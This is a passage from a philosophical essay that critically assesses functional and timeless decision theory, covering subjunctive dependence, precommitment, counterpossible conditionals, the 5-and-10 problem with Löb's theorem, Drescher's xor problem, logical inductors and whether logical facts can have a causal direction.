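A scribe can copy digits without doing any arithmetic, so this isn't the relation they defined. A flame that cooks meat is an even clearer case, since it is hard to find any function that the flame and the meat both compute. The example works only if "subjunctive dependence" covers every case where one thing would have been different if another had been. In that broad sense the claim is true, or close to it, but only because of how they use the words, and they don't argue for it.

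FDT needs a broad sense of dependence because an agent's graph must contain physical arrows as well as logical ones. An agent at a grill, for example, has to imagine that the flame would change if she turned the knob. Using one name for both kinds of dependence is convenient, but it doesn't make logical dependence as real as physical causation.

### Binding oneself in advance

The precommitment argument relies on which contracts a CDT agent would sign. Without a contract, she knows she will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If she signs a contract before the prediction that binds her to take one box, she can expect $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. After the prediction, she would refuse the same contract even for free, because it would only lose her $1,000. She would refuse a contract not to smoke whenever it was offered.

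The early contract pays because it physically changes what the predictor will find, so this case can't show that a logical link matters. The twin dilemma is a better test, and the argument fails there. Suppose someone enters the agent's sealed room and offers to bind her to cooperate. A CDT agent declines, even if she knows that her twin is getting the same offer, because the contract would cost her $1,000 whatever her twin does. She would sign only if the offer came before she was duplicated, because one signature could then bind both copies and so physically cause what both of them do. So the CDT agent wants to be bound only when the contract can physically affect the other party, not when the link between them is purely logical.

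Wanting to be bound isn't a sign of a logical link. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she will lose 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she accepts each piece and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused them all. She would want to bind herself to stop at some point, even though nobody is predicting or copying her and Meacham stipulates that she treats each choice as independent of the others.

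Yudkowsky and Soares also use precommitment to argue that one-boxing is rational for an agent who never bound herself. They say that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Meacham usefully distinguishes two kinds of binding. One is an extra option, like a contract, that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a plan. The other is willpower, the ability to carry out whatever she has planned.

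If binding is an extra option, its value doesn't show what she should do without it. A homeowner whose house has burned down would have been wise to buy insurance, but he gains nothing by mailing the premium now. If binding is willpower, Meacham points out that it makes no difference to people who follow standard decision theory, because they can't carry out a plan that violates the theory while still following it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents who knew about the setup before the prediction would bind themselves to one-box, and would then take one box when the time came. A causal theorist can agree, because the binding happens early enough to affect the prediction.

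### What good results can show

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more utility. They think the precommitment argument gets its force from the same fact. They conclude only that an agent who wants as much utility as possible should compare imaginary worlds in which her decision procedure has different outputs, not that logical causality is real. They say she can do this without any particular doctrine about free will or possible worlds. This could be excellent advice even if the deflationary reading is correct.

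One-boxers get rich because the predictor studied them and predicted their choices accurately. FDT's success would therefore not have to be a fluke if the relation it relies on didn't exist, as a realist might argue. As Meacham says, causal and evidential theorists agree that EDT agents come away from Newcomb's problem richer, so their winnings don't show which theory is right.

Winning the million doesn't single out one relation either, because EDT agents win it too, as does Salamon's agent who sets her physical make-up. Levinstein and Soares mention that Wolfgang Spohn has defended an unusual version of CDT that takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine a predictor who rewards people for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. Those people's wealth would not show that alphabetical order has any power.

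FDT's results across several problems are better evidence than its result in any one of them. EDT agents pay the termite blackmailer, and Salamon's make-up agent defects against her twin, while FDT agents do well in both cases. But the two sides measure success differently, which is clearest in a problem that Levinstein and Soares take from the philosopher James Joyce.

A citizen has a gun aimed at a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss. Everyone else always hits. In the version Levinstein and Soares work out, inborn wiring sometimes overrides a person's deliberation, and the lesion affects which wiring they have. When deliberation decides, FDT recommends shooting, because the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30)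 + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is more than the 0 for not shooting.

Suppose that the wiring overrides deliberation nine times in ten, and that it favors shooting in 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. If people follow FDT the rest of the time, those who shoot average almost −12, and those who don't shoot get 0. Judged by these averages, FDT's advice looks terrible. Levinstein and Soares reply that shooters may do worse on average, but only because of factors outside FDT's control. Their reply is reasonable, because shooting averages 2 among people whose own deliberation decides.

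But a causal theorist defends two-boxing in the same way. Among people whose box B is already full, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, and the same is true among people whose box B is empty. Each side first decides what the choice does not affect, then compares people for whom that is the same. So anyone who counts up FDT's winnings has already assumed what depends on the decision.

The results show that an agent can't draw the arrows however she likes. If she draws one from *F* to the eye-color predictor's prediction, she will take one box and lose $1,000 for nothing. If she leaves it out when the predictor has modeled her reasoning, she will take both boxes and can expect $979,000 less. This rules out the most extreme deflationary view, on which the graph is purely a matter of taste. But the two predictors also did physically different things, since one studied how the agent thinks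 and the other looked at her eyes. The arrow may stand for a logical relation or only be shorthand for facts like these, and a wrong graph would cost her the same money either way.

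## What it means to suppose that a computation gave a different output

To use the arrows that lead out of *F*, an agent has to suppose that *F* takes each of its possible values in turn. A function with fixed inputs can have only one output, so all but one of these suppositions are impossible. If *F* in fact returns "one box", then "if *F* had returned 'two boxes', box B would probably have been empty" is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part could not have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such conditionals the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Realists about logical causality need such an account even more, because it is hard to see what the dependence could consist in if nothing makes these conditionals true or false.

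### Two views of impossible suppositions

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theory of conditionals about what would have happened, which uses possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone. To evaluate "if the cook had lowered the flame, the meat would have come out rare", we consider the worlds most like ours among those where he lowered the flame. The conditional is true if the meat is rare in all of them.

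If the "if" part of a conditional is impossible, there are no possible worlds where it holds. The conditional is then true by default, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true when the room has no unicorns. So it is true that box B would have been empty if *F* had returned "two boxes", and also true that it would have been full, which means an agent can't use conditionals like these to compare her options.

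Philosophers who accept this result are called vacuists. Lewis thought it reasonable to say that anything would follow from an impossible supposition. Timothy Williamson has defended the view at greater length. He thinks some counterpossibles seem false only because we rely on a rule of thumb: once we accept "if A, then C", we reject "if A, then not C". On his view, the rule works when A is possible but misleads us when A is impossible, because both conditionals are then true.

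Williamson also argues that his opponents have to give up a basic principle of logic, which says that swapping two names for the same thing doesn't change whether a sentence is true. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. Everyone accepts that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, then Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus. Swapping one name gives "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, then Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus", which sounds false to most people who aren't vacuists.

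Daniel Nolan is the best-known defender of the other view. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which is impossible with a ruler and compass. Nolan points out that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. This seems true, while "they would have cared" seems false. Nolan explains this by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranking them all by how similar they are to ours. In the most similar world where Hobbes squares the circle, the children still don't care.

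This helps FDT only if there is a suitable ranking. Suppose 6288 + 1048 had been 7337 instead of 7336. What would 6288 + 1049 have been? Someone who keeps the rule that adding one more raises the total by one will say 7338. Someone who keeps every other sum unchanged will say 7337. Each gives up some true arithmetic to keep the rest, and it is hard to see what would make one answer right. The children are an easy case because they have nothing to do with the circle, but FDT needs answers about things closely connected with the computation.

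### Whether FDT needs counterpossibles

Perhaps FDT can avoid the problem. The number of planets could have been seven, even though eight could not have been seven, because "the number of planets" might have picked out a different number. Kocurek, a causal theorist, points out that "the agent's decision algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the function she actually runs or whichever function she would be running in the imagined scenario. On the second reading, her algorithm could have returned "two boxes", since she might have had a different algorithm.

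Kocurek thinks the second reading still gives the verdicts that FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. It also suits humans, who rarely know exactly which function they run. Schwarz makes a similar suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He sees no reason why the agent can't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant like this and thought it did not avoid the problem. They argue that if the agent imagines running a different function, she must also imagine every predictor of her *actual* function predicting as though that function behaved like the new one, which is again impossible. This argument seems hasty, because a predictor who examined the agent would have examined the other function if she had been running it, and that is an ordinary physical counterfactual.

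The twin dilemma is harder because if the agent in one room had been running a different function, nothing physical would have changed the function in the other room. She can stipulate that she and her twin run the same function in every scenario she imagines, but then she is assuming the connection she wanted to explain. Without that assumption, supposing that she ran a different function gives the same results as for Salamon's agent who sets her own physical make-up. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem and defects against her twin. The counterpossible, which supposes that the same function gave a different output, therefore matters in the same cases as the logical node.

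The two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm" are equivalent for an agent who is certain that she would still be running her actual function even if its output were different. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. He thinks few people meet it, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code might. The condition is demanding because it conflicts with Nolan's proposal that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. In some possible worlds, the agent runs another function that returns "two boxes". Counterfactual Robustness requires her to ignore those worlds and consider an impossible one where her own function returns "two boxes".

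For agents like this, Kocurek lists several existing theories of counterpossibles. Some use impossible worlds, and others extend causal graphs to include necessary facts. He favors an approach he developed with Ethan Jerzak, which needs no impossible worlds because it treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. To suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, we look for ways of reading the symbols that make it true, then check what else is true on those readings.

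This approach also helps with a problem Schwarz raised about probability. An agent who supposes that *F* returned "two boxes" presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. But elementary arithmetic implies that *F* did not return it, so her probabilities are no longer coherent. FDT needs coherent probabilities to calculate expected values. Kocurek replies that we should distinguish the agent's word "not" from our own. She can be certain of a sentence and of what she would write as its negation, while our description of her probabilities still obeys the usual rules.

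Kocurek's reply makes the calculation possible, but doesn't give the agent the numbers to put into it. He says that only some readings are reasonable, and that context determines which. This is closer to the deflationary view than to the realist one, because it makes the truth of the conditional depend on how the speaker is using her words. A realist would do better with impossible worlds and an objective way of ranking them, but nobody has provided such a ranking.

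### Choosing a 6 when a 7 is available

An agent can also reach a false conclusion by treating the supposition as ordinary information. Yudkowsky quotes an example from Drescher in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent is choosing among several actions, including A6, which is worth 6, and A7, which is worth 7. It has worked out the value of A7 but not yet that of A6, and it reasons: "Suppose I choose A6. I always choose the most valuable action, and I know that A7 is worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7."

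The inference is valid, but A6 is worth only 6. The same reasoning would be sensible for an onlooker, who should suspect on seeing a reliable maximizer take A6 that it was worth more than they had thought. The agent's mistake is to evaluate its own action as though it had observed that action. This is Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, applied to a computation.

Yudkowsky uses the same solution as Pearl. When an agent using TDT supposes that the computation returned A6, the agent cuts the output off from everything that logically determines it. The agent therefore draws no conclusion about why the computation returned A6, and A6 keeps its value of 6.

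But surgery can block the inference only if the output has logical parents whose arrows can be cut. These parents are the values of the actions and the rule that picks the largest. The graphs for Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma left them out, so setting *F* cut no arrows there. Once they are in the graph, someone has to decide which mathematical facts come before the output and which come after it.

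Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake. He had meant the example only to show that anyone who reasons about hypotheticals must specify what to hold fixed, and that each choice gives "if" a different meaning. This is compatible with the deflationary reading, but a realist must also claim that one of these meanings is the right one regardless of the agent's purpose.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Some researchers tried to do without a graph by having the agent search for proofs about what each action leads to. The 5-and-10 problem shows how this can go wrong. A program that knows its own code and the rules of the game can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the program takes the 5, it gets *x* dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets *y* dollars". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

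This is less safe than it looks, because the program uses the "if" of formal logic. Such a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the program takes the 5, the statement "if it takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true.

Let *S* be the sentence "if the program takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets $0". Suppose there is a proof of *S*. The program will find it and take the 5. It then gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true, and the second half is true because the program doesn't take the 10. So if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true.

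This would do no harm if *S* had no proof, but Löb's theorem guarantees that it has one. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S*", it can also prove *S*. The system can carry out the argument in the last paragraph, because that argument needs only the program's code and some elementary logic. So the system proves *S*, the program finds the proof, and it takes the $5. (If the program gives up after a fixed number of steps, the limit has to be high enough for it to reach the proof.)

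The theorem is surprising, but the reasoning behind it is short. One can construct a sentence *L* equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *S*".

1. Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can then prove both *L* and the fact that *L* has a proof, and together these give a proof of *S*.
2. By assumption, if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true. So if *L* has a proof, *S* is true.
3. But that is just what *L* amounts to, so we have now proved *L*. Since *L* has a proof, *S* is true.

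The system can carry out all three steps itself, so it proves *S*.

The program never proves anything false. It does take the 5, and its conditional about the 10 is true in the only sense formal logic gives it. But anyone watching can see that it would have got $10 if it had taken the 10. A realist might say that we recognize a logical dependence that the program's "if" leaves out. A simpler explanation is that a $10 bill was lying there, and whoever picked it up would have had $10. We can know this without knowing anything about how the program's function might have been different.

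In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a related method with a similar fault. It checks possible outcomes from best to worst and stops at the first one it can prove some action leads to. Suppose it evaluates a program that always outputs "Low", where "High", "Med" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. The program never outputs "Med", so one can prove that if the program outputs "Med", it gets 3. The method may therefore name "Med" as the program's best action.

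The fault disappears when the method evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action led to the best outcome. It would then take the action, which contradicts the proof. So as long as arithmetic is consistent, the method can never prove that it will reject a particular action. This argument doesn't apply to the program with the two bills, because an empty proof about the 10 makes it reject the 10.

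The protection works only because the agent can't prove in advance what it will do. An observer with more powerful methods may be able to prove it, and then every conditional about a rejected action becomes trivially true for her. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a post on Less Wrong, makes this point and calls the conditionals "ephemeral", because the agent itself will later know which action it was bound to take. The choice seemed open only because the agent hadn't yet worked this out. Agents that assign probabilities to unproved statements, such as logical inductors, have a similar difficulty once they learn which statements are false.

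The proof-based approach can let an agent reason about what would follow if it gave a particular output, but it supports the deflationary reading. It doesn't explain how anything could depend on a computation's output for someone who already knows that output. Soares and Fallenstein weren't satisfied with the approach either. They asked whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and how other algorithms would be affected if one algorithm broke the laws of logic to produce a different output. They said it was not clear that such questions are meaningful.

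### Whether there is any fact about other functions

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog asks whether other mathematical functions would be different if one function returned something other than what it must return. He thinks there is no fact about this. Functional decision theory (FDT) needs an answer even in Newcomb's problem, its most famous case, because the predictor presumably doesn't run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm. Without an answer, he argues, FDT gives no advice.

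An obvious solution is to ask what the agent would *expect* the predictor to have done if she learned that her own algorithm returned "two boxes". Bentham's Bulldog objects that this would turn FDT into a form of EDT. If the predictor looks only for a gene that is common among people who take both boxes, learning her algorithm's output would give the agent evidence about whether she has the gene, so the revised theory would recommend taking one box. FDT is supposed to recommend taking both, as it does with the eye-color predictor.

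When an agent supposes that her algorithm gave a different output, functional decision theory (FDT) could count only what she would learn about other algorithms. This would exclude the gene in the smoking lesion problem, since a gene isn't an algorithm. But one critic of FDT imagines an algorithm that checks whether people have the lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. An agent who follows the revised theory would again refrain from smoking. FDT needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are related that doesn't depend on how well their outputs correlate or on irrelevant similarities, such as whether two people make the same kind of jokes. The critic doesn't believe such a measure exists.

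The charge is much weaker for exact copies. If twins compute the same function, there is only one mathematical fact to change, and changing it changes what both of them do. A predictor who runs the agent's function as one step of a longer program is nearly as easy to handle. If the program's last line is "fill the box if the function returned 'one box'", we know what the predictor would do for each output.

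The real difficulty is a predictor who works from a few notes. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, another Less Wrong discussion, describes the same limit. Even if we knew how to suppose that a function had a different output, the result would only be "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates only with copies of itself that have identical source code. We would still need to say when two different algorithms are similar enough.

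Exact copies don't remove every problem, because a function has many inputs. Schwarz asks whether FDT, if it recommended a different act in one decision problem, would still give its actual recommendations in all the others. If not, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. One can stipulate that the other recommendations stay the same, but this is like supposing that one sum had a different answer while every other sum stayed the same, and one needs a reason to prefer that supposition to the alternatives.

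A realist can fairly reply that ordinary counterfactuals are vague too. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he might have used the atom bomb or catapults, depending on how much of Caesar we keep. But with a gas grill, we can usually keep the laws of nature and change one fact, such as the position of the knob. It is much less clear what to keep in arithmetic, because every truth there is as necessary as every other.

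Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty of supposing that a computation gave a different output as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent only needs to know how predictions of her action would change, and that people seem fairly good at judging this.

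The twin prime example supports only a deflationary account, on which the supposition makes sense while the answer is unknown, because nobody knows yet whether the twin prime conjecture is true. When mathematicians suppose something they know to be false, they usually do it to derive a contradiction. In Schwarz's example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and accept whatever follows, including that there is a larger one. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, anything would be true if FDT recommended two boxes, including that box B would contain a round square. A realist would do better to look for counterpossibles that people take seriously even when they know the mathematics, such as those some philosophers use in accounts of scientific explanation.

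### Whether CDT imagines impossible things too

Yudkowsky and Soares try to turn the objection against causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose a CDT agent faces a predictor who never makes mistakes. The agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had he taken only box B, he will say he would have left with nothing. So he is imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that causal theorists imagine the agent's act changing while the output of the agent's decision function stays the same.

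Schwarz denies this. He thinks that when a causal theorist considers what would happen if the agent took one box, she is considering a scenario in which the agent's decision function also returns "one box". He says that the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't use impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

Schwarz's argument is stronger, because supposing that a function returns something other than what it returns is self-contradictory, while supposing that the predictor is mistaken contradicts only the description of the problem. A predictor with a perfect record could still make her first mistake.

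*ECL potential objections and FAQ*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed that further challenges CDT. An agent must choose between two bets on the proposition *P* that the past state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better whether *P* is true or false, and she can't affect the past, so a causal theorist seems bound to recommend it. But if she takes Bet 1, *P* is false, and she is certain to lose $1. If she takes Bet 2 in a deterministic world, *P* is true, and she is certain to win $1. She could win $10 only by taking Bet 1 in a world whose past caused her to take Bet 2, which is impossible.

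Bentham's Bulldog says that CDT doesn't have to hold the initial conditions fixed. This removes the contradiction, but if the distant past can differ in the scenario where the agent acts differently, even though her act doesn't cause the difference, a causal theorist needs to explain why the contents of box B can't differ too. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that some of Ahmed's examples support EDT, and thinks we need a new account. He evaluates an option only at possible worlds that match ours in every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect.

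None of this shows that logical causality is real. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that CDT also imagines impossible things, then the two theories are alike in this respect, which supports the parity reading. That would not settle whether either theory's hypotheticals describe anything outside the agent's mind.

### Forgetting what one will do

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Less Wrong contributor Chris Leong argues that we can ask what would happen if a function returned *b* when it really returns *a* only by changing somebody's model of the world, because the question "doesn't strictly make sense" as a claim about the world itself. He therefore proposes erasing some of what we know until more than one consistent story remains, and then comparing the stories, so that we never have to suppose something impossible.

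In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent who sees the million already knows that she will take one box, so only one story is consistent and she has nothing to decide. Leong has her forget both what she will choose and that the box is full, since a full box would reveal her choice. Two stories are now possible. In one, she sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. The first is better, so she should take one box.

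The 5-and-10 problem also disappears. An agent that remembers it maximizes value can only take the 10, so again there is nothing to decide. If it forgets this and remembers only that it takes the 5 with some probability *p* and the 10 otherwise, it can compare the values of *p* and see that 0 is best. Some proof-based methods keep an agent from predicting itself, and Leong regards these as ways of acting as though it had forgotten that it maximizes value.

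The agent has to be careful about how much she forgets. Leong imagines that people who take one box are later offered a choice of $1,000 or $2,000, while those who take both are offered a choice of nothing or $10 million. If the agent forgets everything about how she decides, she can't say what taking one box is worth, because she no longer knows which amount she would choose next. Leong suggests that she compare complete plans instead. The best plan is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, for a total of $10,001,000. The best plan that begins with taking one box brings her $1,002,000.

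This is the clearest of the replies, and it openly accepts the deflationary reading. But it doesn't show that the reading is correct, because the agent still needs to know what else to change when she imagines herself choosing differently. Leong's formal suggestion is to replace the function *f* with a similar function *f′* that returns *b*, and to do the same in every process subjunctively linked to it. He doesn't say how similar *f′* must be, and the agent must already know which processes are linked before she can use the method, so the original problem of working out what else to change remains.

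Leong thinks the links also depend on what people know. Suppose two people will both choose option A, whatever they learn about each other. The first learns that the second will choose A, so he treats the second's choice as settled. The second learns that the first will make the same choice as he does, so he treats the first's choice as depending on his own. Leong concludes that subjunctive dependence has more to do with a person's knowledge of the world than with the world itself.

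A realist shouldn't accept this so quickly. If one cook hears that the meat will come out rare, and another hears that the higher the flame, the more well done the meat will be, they too will think about the flame differently. But the meat depends on the flame in both cases, and the news affects only whether the cooks can use that dependence. To say the same about Leong's two people, the realist has to identify something about how they reach their choices that neither piece of news changes. FDT's candidate is that they compute the same function, so the realist's reply works only if there is a fact about whether they do.

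## Whether one logical fact can come before another

Knowing which processes compute the same function would still not determine the direction of FDT's arrows, because computing the same function is a symmetric relation. Something else has to explain why an FDT agent draws an arrow from her decision to the million dollars in box B but no arrow back.

### What correlations reveal about direction

Correlations sometimes show which way the causal arrows point, even without information about timing or experiments. They can't do this for a simple chain, because a → b → c, c → b → a and a ← b → c all fit the same data, however much of it there is.

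Two independent causes of a common effect, by contrast, become correlated once the effect is known. Learning that the gas is on doesn't help a cook guess whether anyone has pressed the igniter. But if he sees that a working grill has no flame, and then learns that the gas is on, he can conclude that nobody pressed the igniter. So if a statistician finds two variables that are independent of each other but each correlate with a third, she can infer that the third doesn't cause either of them.

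She has to assume that the independence isn't a coincidence. Statisticians call this assumption "faithfulness". It would fail if, for example, a drug raised blood pressure in one way and lowered it by exactly the same amount in another, so that the drug and blood pressure looked unrelated.

### Two digits that nobody has worked out

The method needs neither dates nor experiments, so one can try it on mathematics. A mathematician who hasn't worked out a particular distant decimal digit of pi, or one of the square root of 2, thinks each is equally likely to be odd or even, and learning one wouldn't change her estimate for the other.

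Now consider the claim that both digits are odd. She gives it a probability of 1/4, which would rise to 1/2 if she learned that the digit of pi was odd and fall to 0 if she learned that it was even. The claim correlates with each digit, but the digits don't correlate with each other. If she learns that the claim is false, her probability that the digit of pi is odd becomes 1/3, and it falls to 0 if she then learns that the other digit is odd. The digits have become correlated, as two independent causes can when their common effect is known. Most people would also say that both digits are odd because the first is odd and the second is odd, not the other way round.

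"Exactly one of the digits is odd", an exclusive or (xor), looks similar, but its probability is 1/2 and stays at 1/2 whichever digit she learns. No two of the three facts correlate, but any two determine the third. Her probabilities fit a graph in which the xor is the effect of the two digits, and they fit equally well if either digit is the effect of the xor and the other digit. All these graphs violate faithfulness because they have arrows between variables that don't correlate, so she can't use the method to choose among them.

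The trouble comes from the even odds. Suppose she asks whether each digit is *zero*, which has a probability of 1/10.

| Claim about the two digits | Its probability if the claim about pi's digit is true | Its probability if the claim about pi's digit is false | What comes out as the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are odd | 50% | 0% | The claim about both |
| Exactly one is odd | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
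| Exactly one is zero | 90% | 10% | The claim about both |

So the xor of two facts about the same digits has a direction if she asks whether each digit is zero, but not if she asks whether each is odd. It is hard to believe the mathematics differs in this way. If the xor of two facts comes after them, that order shouldn't depend on how likely the facts seemed beforehand.

### Drescher's problem for TDT

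Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) uses an xor to raise a serious problem for TDT. It modifies the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor runs an infallible simulation to find out whether she would take only the large box if she saw $1 million in it. The predictor also picks a digit of pi too far out for her to calculate and computes whether it is zero. He puts the million in the large box if either she would take only that box or the digit is zero, but not both. He tells her the digit's position, and she sees the million.

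Yudkowsky had told Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing various outputs for the second lets us draw new conclusions about the first, given what we currently know. By that definition, the digit of pi depends on the agent's choice. Because the box is full, she knows that the digit isn't zero if she takes one box and is zero if she takes both. If she had a large enough bet on zero, under TDT she would take both boxes to win it. But she has no control over pi. If a thousand agents faced this problem with different digits, about a hundred of the digits would be zero, whatever the agents did.

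Yudkowsky considered two solutions. The first was to construct a complete graph of mathematics, showing which facts make which others true. He preferred the second, which was to separate what an agent learns by observation from what she learns by mathematical reasoning. Looking in a box is the only reason she knows that exactly one claim is true. In a causal graph, her choice and the digit each have an arrow to the box, so setting her choice changes the contents of the box but not the digit.

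The same rule handles a case in which a reliable informant tells a prisoner that she will make the same choice as another player. The other player is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, so cooperating won't change it. The informant found the match by checking both choices, so each choice has an arrow to his report and neither has an arrow to the other. Still, Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked a bit ad hoc.

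Drescher doubted that anyone could reliably distinguish knowledge gained by mathematics from knowledge gained by observation. If a computer reports that it has proved a theorem, it is unclear whether its user has learned the theorem by mathematics or by looking at a screen. The predictor might also work out from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the box will be full, and tell the agent so. She could then know it as a mathematical fact without looking in the box. Drescher also asked what would prevent a graph of mathematical facts from containing cycles. If someone had a reliable way to work out what would follow from a different mathematical fact, he saw no reason not to apply it directly to the decision and leave out the rest of TDT.

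In the discussion of Drescher's post, Yudkowsky almost gave up the idea that logical dependence has a direction within mathematics. He noted that "if not A, then B", "if not B, then A" and "A or B" are equivalent in classical logic, which gives no reason to prefer one. He suggested keeping mathematical uncertainty in a network of symmetric inferences and building a directed graph of physical events on top of it. Arrows could then run from mathematics to physics, but not from one mathematical fact to another. He did find it intuitive that the agent's decision controls the xor and leaves the digit fixed, rather than controlling the digit and leaving the xor fixed. But he noted that all three are constants, so changing any of them makes the model equally inconsistent.

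The test for common effects partly supports the arrows he wanted. Suppose that before she looks, the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she would take only the large box. The box then has a 90% chance of being full if she would take only that box, and a 10% chance if she wouldn't. It has a 20% chance of being full if the digit is zero, and an 80% chance if it isn't. Her choice and the digit are independent, and both correlate with whether the box is full, so by this test the box's being full is their common effect.

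If she is completely undecided, however, she can learn nothing about the digit from the box, and her choice could just as well be an effect of both the box and the digit. Neither graph has an arrow into the digit, so she still has no reason to take both boxes for the sake of her bet. But the graphs differ on whether the million depends on her choice, which is what TDT was supposed to explain. It would be strange if the answer depended on whether she had a hunch about what she would do.

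### Forgetting what one knows

The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* applies this kind of test to logical facts in general and illustrates logical causation with an arithmetic example. A positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases (3 and 5, and 27 and 25). It seems natural to say that there are two cases partly because 27 − 25 = 2, but odd to say that 27 − 25 = 2 because there are two cases.

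The post's proposal to infer the causal arrows from a reasoner's probabilities works only while she doesn't know the facts. Once Drescher's agent has seen the million, her choice and the digit are perfectly linked, so her probabilities give the link no direction. The author therefore has her forget everything she has observed downstream of her decision, cut the arrows into the decision, and then suppose that she takes one box or two. Because she forgets that the box is full, the probability that the digit is zero returns to 10% and stays there whichever choice she supposes.

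This is the right result, but she has to know what is downstream before she can forget it. One suggestion is that she start with an intuitive guess at the graph, check it against her probabilities, and revise it until the two match.

If the mathematician with the two digits returns to an earlier state of mind, she may not get the right arrows, because the arrows depend on what evidence she had at the time. Suppose one friend has calculated the digit of pi and gives her a hint that leaves her 80% sure it is odd. Another friend has calculated both digits but will only say whether exactly one is odd. He says that exactly one is, and she trusts him enough to be 90% sure of it.

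She treats pi's digit and the xor as independent, but both correlate with the digit of the square root of 2, which she now thinks has a 26% chance of being odd. By the test for common effects, that digit is therefore an effect of pi's digit and the xor, which nobody would accept. If she forgets both tips, she returns to even odds, and the test gives no direction. The test doesn't put the two digits before their xor in either case, and the wrong arrows came from the tips she happened to get, not from the digits themselves.

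Another proposal replaces her with a logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It works like a betting market on mathematical statements. The traders are computer programs, and the price of each statement, between 0 and 1, is the inductor's probability that it is true. The inductor receives new theorems every day. It sets prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept overpricing claims that digits of pi are zero, a trader could make money forever by betting against them. So unless a fast program can find a pattern in the digits, the inductor comes to price such claims at about 0.1 long before it can calculate the digits. To find the direction between two known facts, one would look at the inductor's prices on a day before it had settled them.

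This doesn't remove the dependence on the reasoner. The definition restricts an inductor only in the long run, so an inductor with arbitrary prices on the first thousand days could still qualify. Two inductors could therefore give opposite arrows on the same early day. A realist might avoid depending on any one inductor's history by using what all inductors eventually learn about a long series of similar claims. But for claims that a particular digit of pi is odd, they would all learn to give even odds, which leave the xor without a direction.

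### Counting the work

The remaining proposal in *Operationalizing FDT* is to measure how much the arguments for two facts, A and B, overlap. When the arguments are proofs, one can add the lengths of the shortest proof of A and the shortest proof of B, then subtract the length of the shortest proof of both together. If the result is zero, the two proofs have nothing in common.

The overlap between two facts is the same in both directions, so it can't show which comes first, but the overlaps among three facts can give a direction. Suppose it takes at least 1,000 steps to calculate the digit of pi and 2,000 to calculate the digit of the square root of 2, and that the two calculations have no steps in common. If there is no shortcut, finding out whether exactly one digit is odd (their xor) takes about 3,000 steps. The xor then shares 1,000 steps with the first digit and 2,000 with the second,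 while the digits share none with each other. By this measure, the xor is the effect of the two digits, even though each digit was equally likely to be odd or even, and this doesn't change once everyone knows the answers.

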